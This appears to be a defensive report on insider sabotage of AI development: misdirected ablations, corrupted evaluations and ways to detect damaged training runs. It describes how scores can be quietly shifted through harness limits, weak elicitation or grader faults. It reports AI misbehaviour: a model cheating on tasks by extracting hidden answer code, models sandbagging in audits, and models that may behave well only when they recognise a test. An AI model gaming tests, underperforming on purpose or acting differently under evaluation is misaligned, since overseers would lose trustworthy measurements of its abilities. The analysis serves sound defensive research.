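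There are reasons to doubt that one person could do much damage this way. The manual's plan depended on thousands of saboteurs each causing a little waste. It also calls purposeful stupidity "contrary to human nature" and says that people need encouragement to keep it up, which an isolated employee would not get. A head of research has far more influence than a factory worker, but also has more colleagues who notice when projects stall. Because the manual is a training document rather than a study, it is evidence only of what the agency thought would work.

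### The German graphite measurements

A scientific dispute from the same war shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from a deliberate act. German physicists trying to build a nuclear reactor needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. A moderator must also absorb very few neutrons. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was scarce.

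In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how strongly a very pure industrial graphite absorbed neutrons, and Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable. The Germans worked with heavy water and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one with graphite in December 1942. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, later blamed Bothe, saying that air between the pieces of graphite had absorbed neutrons and spoiled the measurement.

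Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstructed the experiment and found that Heisenberg's explanation was wrong. Bothe had measured how far neutrons spread through the graphite and used that distance, *d*, to calculate the absorption:

*σ*ₐ = 1/(3*N*²*σ*ₛ*d*²)

Here *σ*ₐ and *σ*ₛ measure how readily carbon atoms absorb and scatter neutrons, and *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume. Bothe used 4 barns for the scattering, but a modern simulation gives 4.93. As a result, he put the graphite's absorption at 9.2 millibarns, when it was really about 7.7. If the graphite had contained even 1 percent air, the true figure would have been 17.7, so air gaps cannot have mattered much.

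Bothe made a bigger error when he separated the carbon's absorption from that of its impurities. He burned some of the graphite, measured the absorption of the ash and subtracted it. But boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, can escape when graphite burns, and Bothe had been told that a colleague's tests found none. He therefore attributed the boron's absorption to the carbon, and gave pure carbon an absorption cross-section of 7.5 millibarns instead of about 3.2. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8.

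Fermi's team used the same wrong value for scattering, and two weeks before Bothe's experiment Fermi also found less than half the absorption he expected in the ash of his graphite. His colleague Leo Szilard suspected that boron was escaping, but a physicist at one of their suppliers thought the loss would be small. The Americans later found a source of unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and Park and colleagues credit the American success to this material rather than to better theory.

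The Germans also found the boron. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, measured it in Bothe's type of graphite within months, though Bothe apparently never heard of the result directly. The army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them. When it reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Park and colleagues think this decision was reasonable, since Germany lacked good coke and needed what it had for steel.

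Accounts of Bothe's result differ. *Walther Bothe's Graphite* (Reed, 2020) calls the measurement mistaken. Reed later co-wrote *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which calls it "absolutely correct" and cites Park and colleagues in support. That overstates what Park and colleagues found. Bothe was roughly right about the graphite he tested but badly wrong about carbon itself. Popp and colleagues also say that the army chose heavy water because of this measurement, but they date the choice to May 1940, eight months before Bothe and Jensen made the measurement.

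Repeating an experiment gives little protection if both teams take a wrong number from the same source, as Fermi's and Bothe's teams did with the scattering value. The episode also shows that secrecy can keep a correction from the person who needs it. An AI developer that hides experiments from most of its staff to prevent theft runs the same risk.

### The dispute over Heisenberg's intentions

Heisenberg accused Bothe of a mistake, not of sabotage. The argument about intent is over whether Heisenberg and his colleagues deliberately held the project back. According to HistoryNet, he claimed after the war that they had misled the Nazi government because the thought of giving Hitler an atomic bomb was horrible. The journalist Thomas Powers accepted this claim in his 1993 book *Heisenberg's War*.

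This side relies heavily on Heisenberg's later statements and on the lack of a large German effort to build a bomb. His recollections are weak evidence. Landsman (2002), in *Getting even with Heisenberg*, finds that Heisenberg reported some conversations as he wished they had gone, and that his memoir never says he would have refused to build a bomb. Landsman also argues that the lack of a large German effort does not need a secret act of resistance to explain it.

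Others think the scientists failed because they did not understand the problem. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of the Allied mission that investigated the project, argued this in 1947, though he later corrected several factual errors. *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, by the historian Paul Lawrence Rose, relies on German reports that treated a bomb as an exploding reactor, and on the Farm Hall transcripts, which record the private conversations of ten German scientists whom the Allies interned in England in 1945. A reviewer in Physics World thinks Heisenberg's talks from 1942 and 1943 show a better understanding than Rose allows.

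The Farm Hall transcripts have persuaded many people that none of the German scientists was holding back. Perutz, in *War on Heisenberg*, says that they finally settle whether the Germans would not or could not build a bomb. A review in The New York Review of Books points out that, apart from one tentative remark, none of the scientists gave moral objections as the reason for having no bomb. But Heisenberg also said, ambiguously, that they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend in 1942 that the government put 120,000 men to work on it. The near-absence of moral discussion is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Allies transcribed only the parts they considered important, most of them about bomb technology, as Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* explains.

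Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German nuclear project, works mainly from about 400 secret German reports. Popp and colleagues summarise his view as being that the scientists did what they could with the resources they had, and that the army withdrew when the war turned and the army needed quick results. Gottstein likewise rejects scruples, sabotage and incompetence as explanations, and says the project stopped because a bomb would have taken too long to build and been too expensive to affect the war.

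In *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, Popp and de Klerk (2023) make the most interesting recent argument that the scientists held back deliberately. They point out that the scientists did no work on plutonium or bomb design, kept their reactor experiments too small to sustain a chain reaction and never asked for more money or staff in their reports. They conclude that the scientists "renounced a possible success" so as not to interest politicians in a bomb. But people also leave work undone because they are afraid, short of materials or busy with something else. In a 2026 article with Reed, Popp and de Klerk write that "we will never know" whether the scientists wanted to keep their distance from a brutal regime.

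Park and colleagues used modern data to recalculate Bothe's result and find his error, but historians have not been able to establish Heisenberg's motives, even with eighty years, hundreds of captured reports and secret recordings. Similarly, an AI developer that finds a false ablation result can retrain the small models and get the right answer within days or weeks, but it probably won't be able to establish the researcher's motives.

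### Whether this is the gravest form of sabotage

Misdirected research is arguably the worst thing an insider could do to a training run. A single false conclusion can send hundreds of honest people in the wrong direction and can outlast the model it was meant for. The insider can always claim to have read the data differently. The insider may also target safety research, which Delaney and colleagues list among the things a rogue employee could undermine. A developer that wrongly rejects a good safety method won't see the loss in its benchmark scores.

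The argument gives too little weight to other people's work. If two teams inside a company compete to improve the same part of a model, an insider has to mislead both, and the losing team has a strong reason to repeat the winner's experiments. Competitors also publish some of their methods, and if one reports success with an idea the developer has rejected, someone will probably try it again. Recovering three of the five methods in the earlier example would cut the penalty from 28 percent to about 10 percent. Publication offers the least protection for the most valuable methods, because competitors have the most reason to keep those secret.

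The saboteur also has to know which methods are good. Developers run these experiments because even their best researchers can't tell in advance which methods will work, and results on small models can reverse at larger sizes. Suppose that one idea in ten is useful and that the insider can't tell which. They would have to block about 50 ideas to stop five useful ones, and blocking the other 45 would help the company. A researcher with unusually good judgement could do more harm with fewer rejections, but a developer has few such people, and their colleagues pay close attention to what they say.

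Misdirected research is therefore probably the hardest form of sabotage to discover, but it is much less certain that it is the most serious. The case for that is most convincing when a few people control an experiment that nobody else can afford to run, as with the last and largest tests before committing to the large run. Those tests influence the decision most and cost the most to repeat.

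## Corrupted evaluations: false readings of what a model can do

A developer that doubts an ablation result can retrain a few small models to check it, but nobody repeats a frontier run just to find out how good the model should have been. After the run, evaluations are the main evidence of what the model can do.

No public case appears to involve an insider corrupting an AI developer's evaluations. But there is good evidence of how much honest mistakes and ordinary choices change results, which gives some idea of how much an insider could change them.

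### Six parts and two directions

An evaluation starts with a set of questions or tasks for the model. Software called the harness presents them and limits the model's tools, time and memory. Someone decides how hard to try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, including how to prompt the model, how many attempts to allow and whether to give it extra training first. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, marks each answer. Someone then combines the marks into a single figure, and someone writes the report that managers read.

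| Part | What a corrupted result looks like | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Correct answers fail, or the model does much better on public items than on new ones | Experts solve a random sample; outsiders write fresh items |
| Harness | Many crashes and timeouts; a different score on another team's machines | A second team runs the same checkpoint on its own harness |
| Elicitation | The score jumps after a better prompt or brief training | Another team tries to raise the score |
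| Grader | Marks that a careful reader of the answers would not give | People regrade a random sample of passes and failures |
| Aggregation | The headline figure depends on one debatable choice | Someone else recalculates it from the result of every attempt |
| Report | Missing runs, or test conditions that don't match the logs | A reviewer compares the report with a list of all runs launched |

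The harm from a false score depends on what the test measures and whether the score is too high or too low. On a test of useful ability, a score that is too low can lead managers to discard a good model and pay for another run, while one that is too high can hide damage that someone did to the model earlier. On a test of dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, a falsely low score hides the danger. On a test of safe behaviour, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, a falsely high score lets an unsafe model pass the threshold for release.

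Some of these errors are harder to catch than others, because people look hardest at results they dislike. If a flagship model scores ten points below its forecast, engineers will probably start searching the harness for bugs that day. Few people search for bugs when a model does better than expected or shows no dangerous abilities in testing. An insider's false score is therefore likely to go undetected longest when it is the score managers hoped for.

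### Faulty questions and faulty graders

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, graded by tests that the model can't see. OpenAI built it in 2024 from a larger collection, after three experts had reviewed each task. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 59.4 percent of 138 audited tasks. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One test, for example, rejected any solution that lacked a function with a particular name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the model hadn't been asked to add.

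That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. Faults in the test may therefore account for most of the apparent limit on the models' ability.

Other errors pushed scores up. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact task wording for at least some tasks, evidently because the models had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from memorized material. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, so a plausible total score is poor evidence that the tasks and the grader are sound.

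The audit also shows that people tend to check the tasks models struggle with. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because one of its models had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. This is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, but it works badly for finding tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. The company estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers thought that 9.4 percent of the tasks had tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass, while the automated review found this problem in 4.1 percent.

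The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score only 66 to 73 percent, depending on which count of broken tasks is right, so the top score must include passes on broken tasks. Incomplete tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

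Expert review did not prevent the same problem in mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, from mathematicians and had other experts check each one. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. But by May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the new version released that June, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. The reviews may have counted errors differently, but a gap this large suggests that the second reviewers missed most of the errors.

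Comparing answers across models is an easy way to find some of these errors. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a public problem with a mistake in its wording, which several models had been answering correctly as worded. When unrelated models keep giving the same "wrong" answer, the question and the answer key should be checked. This works for both accidental and deliberate errors, although models that learned from the same flawed text could also agree on a wrong answer.

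A false score matters more when a model is measured against a fixed threshold than when models are compared with each other. Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete tasks through a computer's command line. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. After they fixed these, the scores of 19 systems rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed. Someone using the faulty test to choose the best of those systems would probably have chosen well, but could easily have been wrong about whether a system had reached 60 percent.

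When an AI model grades evaluations, one fault in the grader can affect many of them at once. Delaney and colleagues list such graders among the things a saboteur could corrupt. Developers often use the same kind of grader in reinforcement learning, so a corrupted grader used for both could make the model worse and then score it highly. Regrading a sample by hand provides an independent check, as long as the people doing it can't see the original marks.

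### The harness and the effort behind a score

The machines that run a test can change its result. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) compared Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores under six different limits on computing resources, using the same model, harness software and tasks. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

Raising the test's memory limits had two effects. First, it reduced infrastructure errors. With strict limits, the system shut down 5.8 percent of attempts because of errors such as a brief excess of memory use, compared with 0.5 percent without limits. Most of those attempts would have failed anyway, so raising the limits to three times the recommended level made the test more stable without clearly changing the score. Second, above that level, the model could use methods that needed a lot of memory,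 and it solved tasks that it couldn't solve before. Changing the memory limit can therefore change which ability the test measures.

An insider who set the test's memory and time limits could justify a strict limit as saving resources and a generous one as fair. The log of failed attempts is more informative than the justification because it separates crashes from wrong answers. A second team can also repeat the test with ample memory and time to see whether the score changes. Terminal-Bench now sets its task limits this way.

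Harness settings also change over time. The FrontierMath harness forces a model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and stops any calculation after 30 seconds. Epoch publishes a numbered list of changes to such settings. One change allowed a run to count even if up to 2 percent of its samples failed. Anyone can use the list to check whether a jump in scores coincided with a change in the test. A developer could keep a similar list internally.

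Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because a tester who tries only one simple prompt still produces a real score. The obvious check is to have someone else try harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but brief training on a correct example did. The same training sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming on purpose, so a jump in the score shows that the first score was too low, but not that anyone intended it.

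A multiple-choice score well below chance can be evidence of hidden ability. A model that guesses on 200 questions with four options will get about 50 right, give or take about 6. If it gets only 30 right, something is probably steering it away from the correct answers, which requires knowing them. Psychologists use this principle to detect patients who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models instructed to underperform, but those models favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers. A score at or above chance therefore doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance by the model or sabotage by whoever tested it.

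### Three readings of one model

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and got three very different results. METR expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. It fits a curve of this form to the model's successes and failures:

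*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding attempts with cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

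Each of these rules is defensible. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the work, but marking it as a failure implies that the model can't, which may also be wrong. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so the highest figure is at least nine times the length of any task METR set. METR published all three figures but considered none of them robust. An analyst who wanted a particular answer could have reported just one and given a respectable reason for choosing it.

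Less conspicuous choices also affect the results. In March, METR (2026) examined its own statistical assumptions after correcting a mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by up to a quarter. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Replacing the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes also lowered its time horizon, from 12 hours to 9, because those few failures had made the fitted curve shallower and pushed the point of 50% success out to longer tasks.

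Some of the task lengths are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and had estimated the rest. Its later analysis suggests that four out of five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Anyone checking a time horizon needs those estimates as well as the result of every attempt, because a wrong length would affect the time horizon even if every attempt were scored correctly.

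### Who relies on the number

These measurements inform safety decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the highest of which is Critical. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's own measurement was too uncertain to support this conclusion, so METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

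OpenAI's testers produced those scores, and METR used them in its judgement, which outside readers may treat as a check on OpenAI. If an insider had lowered the scores, OpenAI and METR could both have underestimated the model, and their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation. There is no sign that this happened. METR also had direct access to the model, including its unedited reasoning, so it might have noticed a large discrepancy. A modest one would have been much harder to notice because METR's own estimates ranged from 11 to over 270 hours.

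METR discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. It reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Most readers of evaluation reports know less than METR did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

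Managers may not know much more than outsiders. They often see one figure per test, and the person who chose the prompts, the memory limit and the rule for scoring cheating may be the only one who knows how much those choices affect the figure. A developer can rely less on that person by fixing the scoring rule before anyone sees the results, and by having a second team repeat the few tests that decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

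### What a standard error covers

Statistics can show whether a difference between two scores is larger than chance would explain. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly 76.5 to 83.5 percent.

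In practice the uncertainty is often larger. Questions about the same passage are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error. Results also vary when the same model repeats the same test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

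Random variation in scores helps an insider who wants to move a score by two or three points, because colleagues will reasonably attribute the change to chance. Repeating the test reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a faulty harness turns a true score of 80 percent into 76. With 500 questions, the interval around the false score is about 3.7 points on either side. With 5,000 questions it shrinks to 1.2 points, so the larger test makes the wrong score look more precise. Anthropic makes the same point about computing resources, whose effect on scores comes on top of the statistical interval.

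To find bias, a developer has to change the component it suspects, such as the test harness. A second team could run the same 500 questions on a harness it built itself. If the model scored 76 percent on one harness and 80 percent on the other, the difference would be only about one and a half times its standard error, which is weak evidence of bias. Comparing the results question by question would be much more informative. If the model failed the same 20 questions every time on one harness and passed them every time on the other, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and engineers would know which questions to examine.

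### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel scandal is a well-documented case of people inside a company corrupting a test. Regulators approved cars based partly on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software let the emission controls work fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

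Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. One of its engineers, James Liang, had already admitted that he and his colleagues designed the software after realising that their engine could not meet American standards and still appeal to customers.

The first clear evidence came from engineers at West Virginia University, whom the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. They put portable equipment in three cars, two of them Volkswagens, and reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Both had met the standard in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator kept testing and found that the recall had not worked. The company admitted the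 deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models.

The engineers deceived regulators for their company's benefit, so this wasn't sabotage as defined here. An insider at an AI developer would be deceiving their own employer. But repeating the test elsewhere would probably have given the same wrong answer, as with the fast16 malware. The university's engineers found the problem because they measured the same gases under conditions the software wasn't designed for.

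Like Volkswagen's cars, an AI model could behave well only when it recognises a test, whether or not someone trained it to. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in. The nearest equivalent to a road test is to compare a model's test results with its behaviour on real work that looks nothing like a benchmark. Researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission, but outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them, because the model sits on the developer's servers.

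## Noticing that a run has been damaged

A developer can't tell from a loss of 1.9 alone whether a model is worse than it should be. The developer needs something to compare the run with, such as a forecast made beforehand, records of earlier runs, repeated small runs, or a replay of part of the run from a checkpoint. These comparisons can show that something is wrong, but not who caused it or whether it was deliberate.

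### Turning a loss gap into compute

Small gaps in loss can be expensive. Suppose that loss falls with compute according to

*L* = *k*/*C*ᵅ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, *k* is a constant and *α* is 0.05, an early published value that serves here as an illustration. If damage wastes 10 percent of the compute, the loss is 1/0.9⁰·⁰⁵ times what it should be, a rise of about 0.5 percent. Working backwards, a loss that is 1 percent too high means the run wasted 1 − 1/1.01²⁰ of its compute, or about 18 percent. On the $432 million run in the earlier example, that is $78 million.

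Real curves flatten out towards a minimum. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

*L* = 1.030 + 60.894/*C*⁰·⁰⁸⁴

By this formula, wasting 10 percent of the compute raises the loss by 0.45 percent in a run of 10²¹ calculations, but by only 0.28 percent in a run 10,000 times larger. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since the paper's largest run used roughly 3 × 10²¹ calculations. If the formula holds that far, the same proportion of waste becomes harder to notice as runs grow, even though the wasted compute costs more.

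### How far honest runs and forecasts miss

Two runs with the same settings don't reach exactly the same loss, because each starts from random weights and usually sees its data in a random order. Researchers measure this variation by training the same model several times with different random seeds. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) reports an average loss of 4.577 and a standard deviation of 0.012 across five seeds for a 124-million-parameter model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model. That standard deviation was nearly as large when only the starting weights or only the data order varied, so fixing one of them removes little of the noise.

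Much less is known about large models. *SPICE* (2026) uses one seed per configuration and notes that other pretraining studies do the same because repeat runs cost too much.

Forecasts vary in quality. Ajroldi and colleagues left their 1.7-billion-parameter models out of the fit and then predicted their losses. The widely used Chinchilla formula, which treats the effects of model size and data as separate, had a typical error of 0.0174, compared with 0.0056 for a newer formula that lets the two interact. Both formulas were fitted to the same runs, so the choice of formula alone can determine whether damage is visible.

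The open-source project Marin made a longer forecast, predicting the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter run to within 0.2 percent with 300 times less compute than the run itself, according to its model page *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to make predictions for models up to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8 percent. That may be accurate enough for deciding how much data to use, which was the paper's purpose, but an error that large would hide almost any sabotage.

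| Source of variation | Difference in loss | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds, 124 million parameters | 0.26% | 5% |
| Marin's forecast | up to 0.2% | up to 4% |
| Ajroldi and colleagues, newer formula | 0.25% | 5% |
| Ajroldi and colleagues, Chinchilla formula | 0.78% | 14% |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 8% | 79% |

The last column uses the illustrative exponent of 0.05. The rows for Ajroldi and colleagues assume a loss of 2.2, roughly what their newer formula gives for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

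### What a forecast can miss

Forecasts become less certain the further they reach beyond the small runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the forecast error caused by a wrong exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of that distance. If the fitted exponent is off by 0.001, the forecast is off by 0.46 percent at 100 times the compute of the largest small run and 0.69 percent at 1,000 times.

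Researchers disagree about how far to extrapolate from small runs. Li (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, reports successful predictions at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs behind the fit. Ajroldi and colleagues say it is unclear whether laws fitted to small models hold much beyond a tenfold increase in scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that laws fitted to models of only a few million parameters can work if researchers tune the models rigorously, but it also advises care. A developer can test its own method with little extra compute by leaving the largest of its small runs out of the fit and trying to predict them.

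Marin registered its forecast before it knew the result, so nobody could adjust the forecast afterwards. Developers worried about insiders should do the same, because someone who can revise a forecast can make a damaged run look normal. Even an honest team may be tempted to blame the forecast when a run falls short.

A forecast of the overall loss can also miss serious damage to one ability. Suppose 1 percent of the text is mathematics and the loss on it is 20 percent too high. If mathematics is about as hard to predict as other text, the overall loss rises by only 0.2 percent, which is no larger than Marin's margin of error. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) warns that perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, is an unreliable indicator of what a model can do.

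Forecasting test results directly can help a developer notice damage. Marin predicts the probability that small models give to the right answer, because that probability improves smoothly while their test scores are still close to chance. It then converts the predicted probabilities into test scores for the large model. A developer could do this for each ability it cares about, but would still miss damage to abilities it didn't forecast.

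### Comparing with earlier runs

By the time the final loss is known, the money for the run has been spent. Comparing the loss curve with those of earlier runs can reveal damage during the run, but raw curves from models of different sizes don't line up. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip company Cerebras, divides each curve by its final loss and plots it against the fraction of training completed. The curves then nearly coincide if the runs have the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and an optimiser that averages its updates over the same fraction of training.

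Comparing loss curves helped one team diagnose a fault in a training run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Even after smoothing, the loss rose noticeably only after 90 percent of training. Comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the trouble had begun at about 60 percent, when the job restarted on a new allocation of machines. The team traced it to a numerical fault in the code that calculates the loss, which occurred only when the software handled data in batches of certain sizes. They fixed the code and restarted from a point before the divergence, and the new curve closely followed the smaller model's.

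The method can be very sensitive. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that the rescaled curves of different models varied about as little as those of different seeds. Poor settings that barely affected the scaling law still produced a visible mismatch. But these were small models trained on simple tasks such as predicting chess moves, and the largest Cerebras model had only 3.9 billion parameters.

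Rescaling also hides some damage. If a fault raises the loss by the same proportion throughout a run, dividing the loss curve by its final value removes the difference. Nobody knows the final loss during a run, so the Cerebras team scaled each new curve to fit the reference between 25 and 50 percent of training. That would hide at least part of any damage that was already there. Dividing by a forecast of the final loss instead would leave early damage visible but add the forecast's error.

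A mismatch with the reference loss curve can also be a false alarm. In the Cerebras runs with the most data per parameter, the larger models' curves drifted from the reference late in training. The team found that the loss was improving unusually fast on the training data but matched projections on held-out text. Engineers who see a mismatch should therefore check the loss on held-out text before they stop a run.

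A developer also needs earlier runs with the same amount of data per parameter and the same optimiser timescale. The published curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't coincide after rescaling because the models differed in both. A developer with no suitable curve can train a smaller model as a reference. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the data to keep the same ratio, so training it takes about a hundredth of the compute.

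### Repeating small runs

Small runs support both the forecasts and the reference curves, so a developer may want to train some of them again to check that the recorded results were true. It can also use small runs to test a suspicious change, by training one group of models with the current code and another with the version from before the change. The number of runs it needs in each group is approximately

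*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds and *δ* is the difference in loss that the developer wants to detect. The value 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. Detecting an effect of one standard deviation takes 16 runs in each group. An effect half that size takes 63.

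For the 124-million-parameter model, whose loss has a standard deviation of 0.012, wasting 5 percent of the compute would raise the loss by about one standard deviation, so the developer would need about 16 runs per group to detect it. Detecting a waste of 10 percent would take only about 4 runs per group, but detecting 1 percent would take more than 400. The formula slightly underestimates how many runs are needed when groups are very small, because the developer has to estimate *σ* from the same few runs.

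A test with two groups of 16 runs requires 32 runs. If each costs a ten-thousandth as much as a $432 million training run, the test costs about $1.4 million. Repeating the $432 million run 32 times would cost nearly $14 billion.

The developer therefore has one result and one forecast for the final run. Suppose that the forecast has a standard error of 0.2 percent and that random seeds add 0.1 percent, for a combined standard error of about 0.22 percent. At the same rates of false alarms and detection, the developer could reliably notice damage only if it raised the loss by at least 0.63 percent, which is equivalent to losing about 12 percent of the compute, or $50 million.

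Some models vary more than others, so it is risky to borrow *σ* from a different experiment. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* also reports five runs of a version with some internal connections removed. One of them ended with a loss roughly 0.47 above the group's average, about 40 times the normal model's standard deviation. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes with nine new seeds each and found that training was highly consistent overall, with a few outliers. In a group of four runs, one outlier could hide real damage or make a harmless change look like damage.

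Using the same seeds in both groups may reduce the noise. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), runs that shared both seeds and had equivalent learning rates differed from each other 4 to 9 times less than runs that differed in one seed. Sharing seeds would probably help much less if a change greatly altered the course of training.

Test scores are a poor substitute for loss in these comparisons. *Physics of Language Models* trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight random seeds and found that accuracy varied greatly on most benchmarks, even when every model saw the data in the same order. A developer that suspects damage to a particular ability may need many more repeated runs than it would to compare losses.

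Small runs can also miss faults that appear only at full size, such as errors in the code that splits the work among thousands of processors. The fault that Bergsma and colleagues described would have been easy to miss in a small run that used a different batch size.

### Replaying part of the run

A replay checks a run's calculations by repeating a few steps from the same starting state with the same batches. The results should be almost the same every time. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that nobody can check a whole run by simply repeating it, because runs that start from different random weights produce different but equally valid models.

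A replay works as follows:

1. During the run, the training program saves checkpoints that include the weights and the optimiser's state. It also records the exact batches and their order, the settings, the state of the random number generators, the software versions and the arrangement of the processors.
2. After each step, it calculates a hash of the model's state and stores it in a log that the run's engineers can't alter unnoticed.
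3. A reviewer chooses steps at random after the program has recorded them, so that nobody knows in advance which steps to leave clean.
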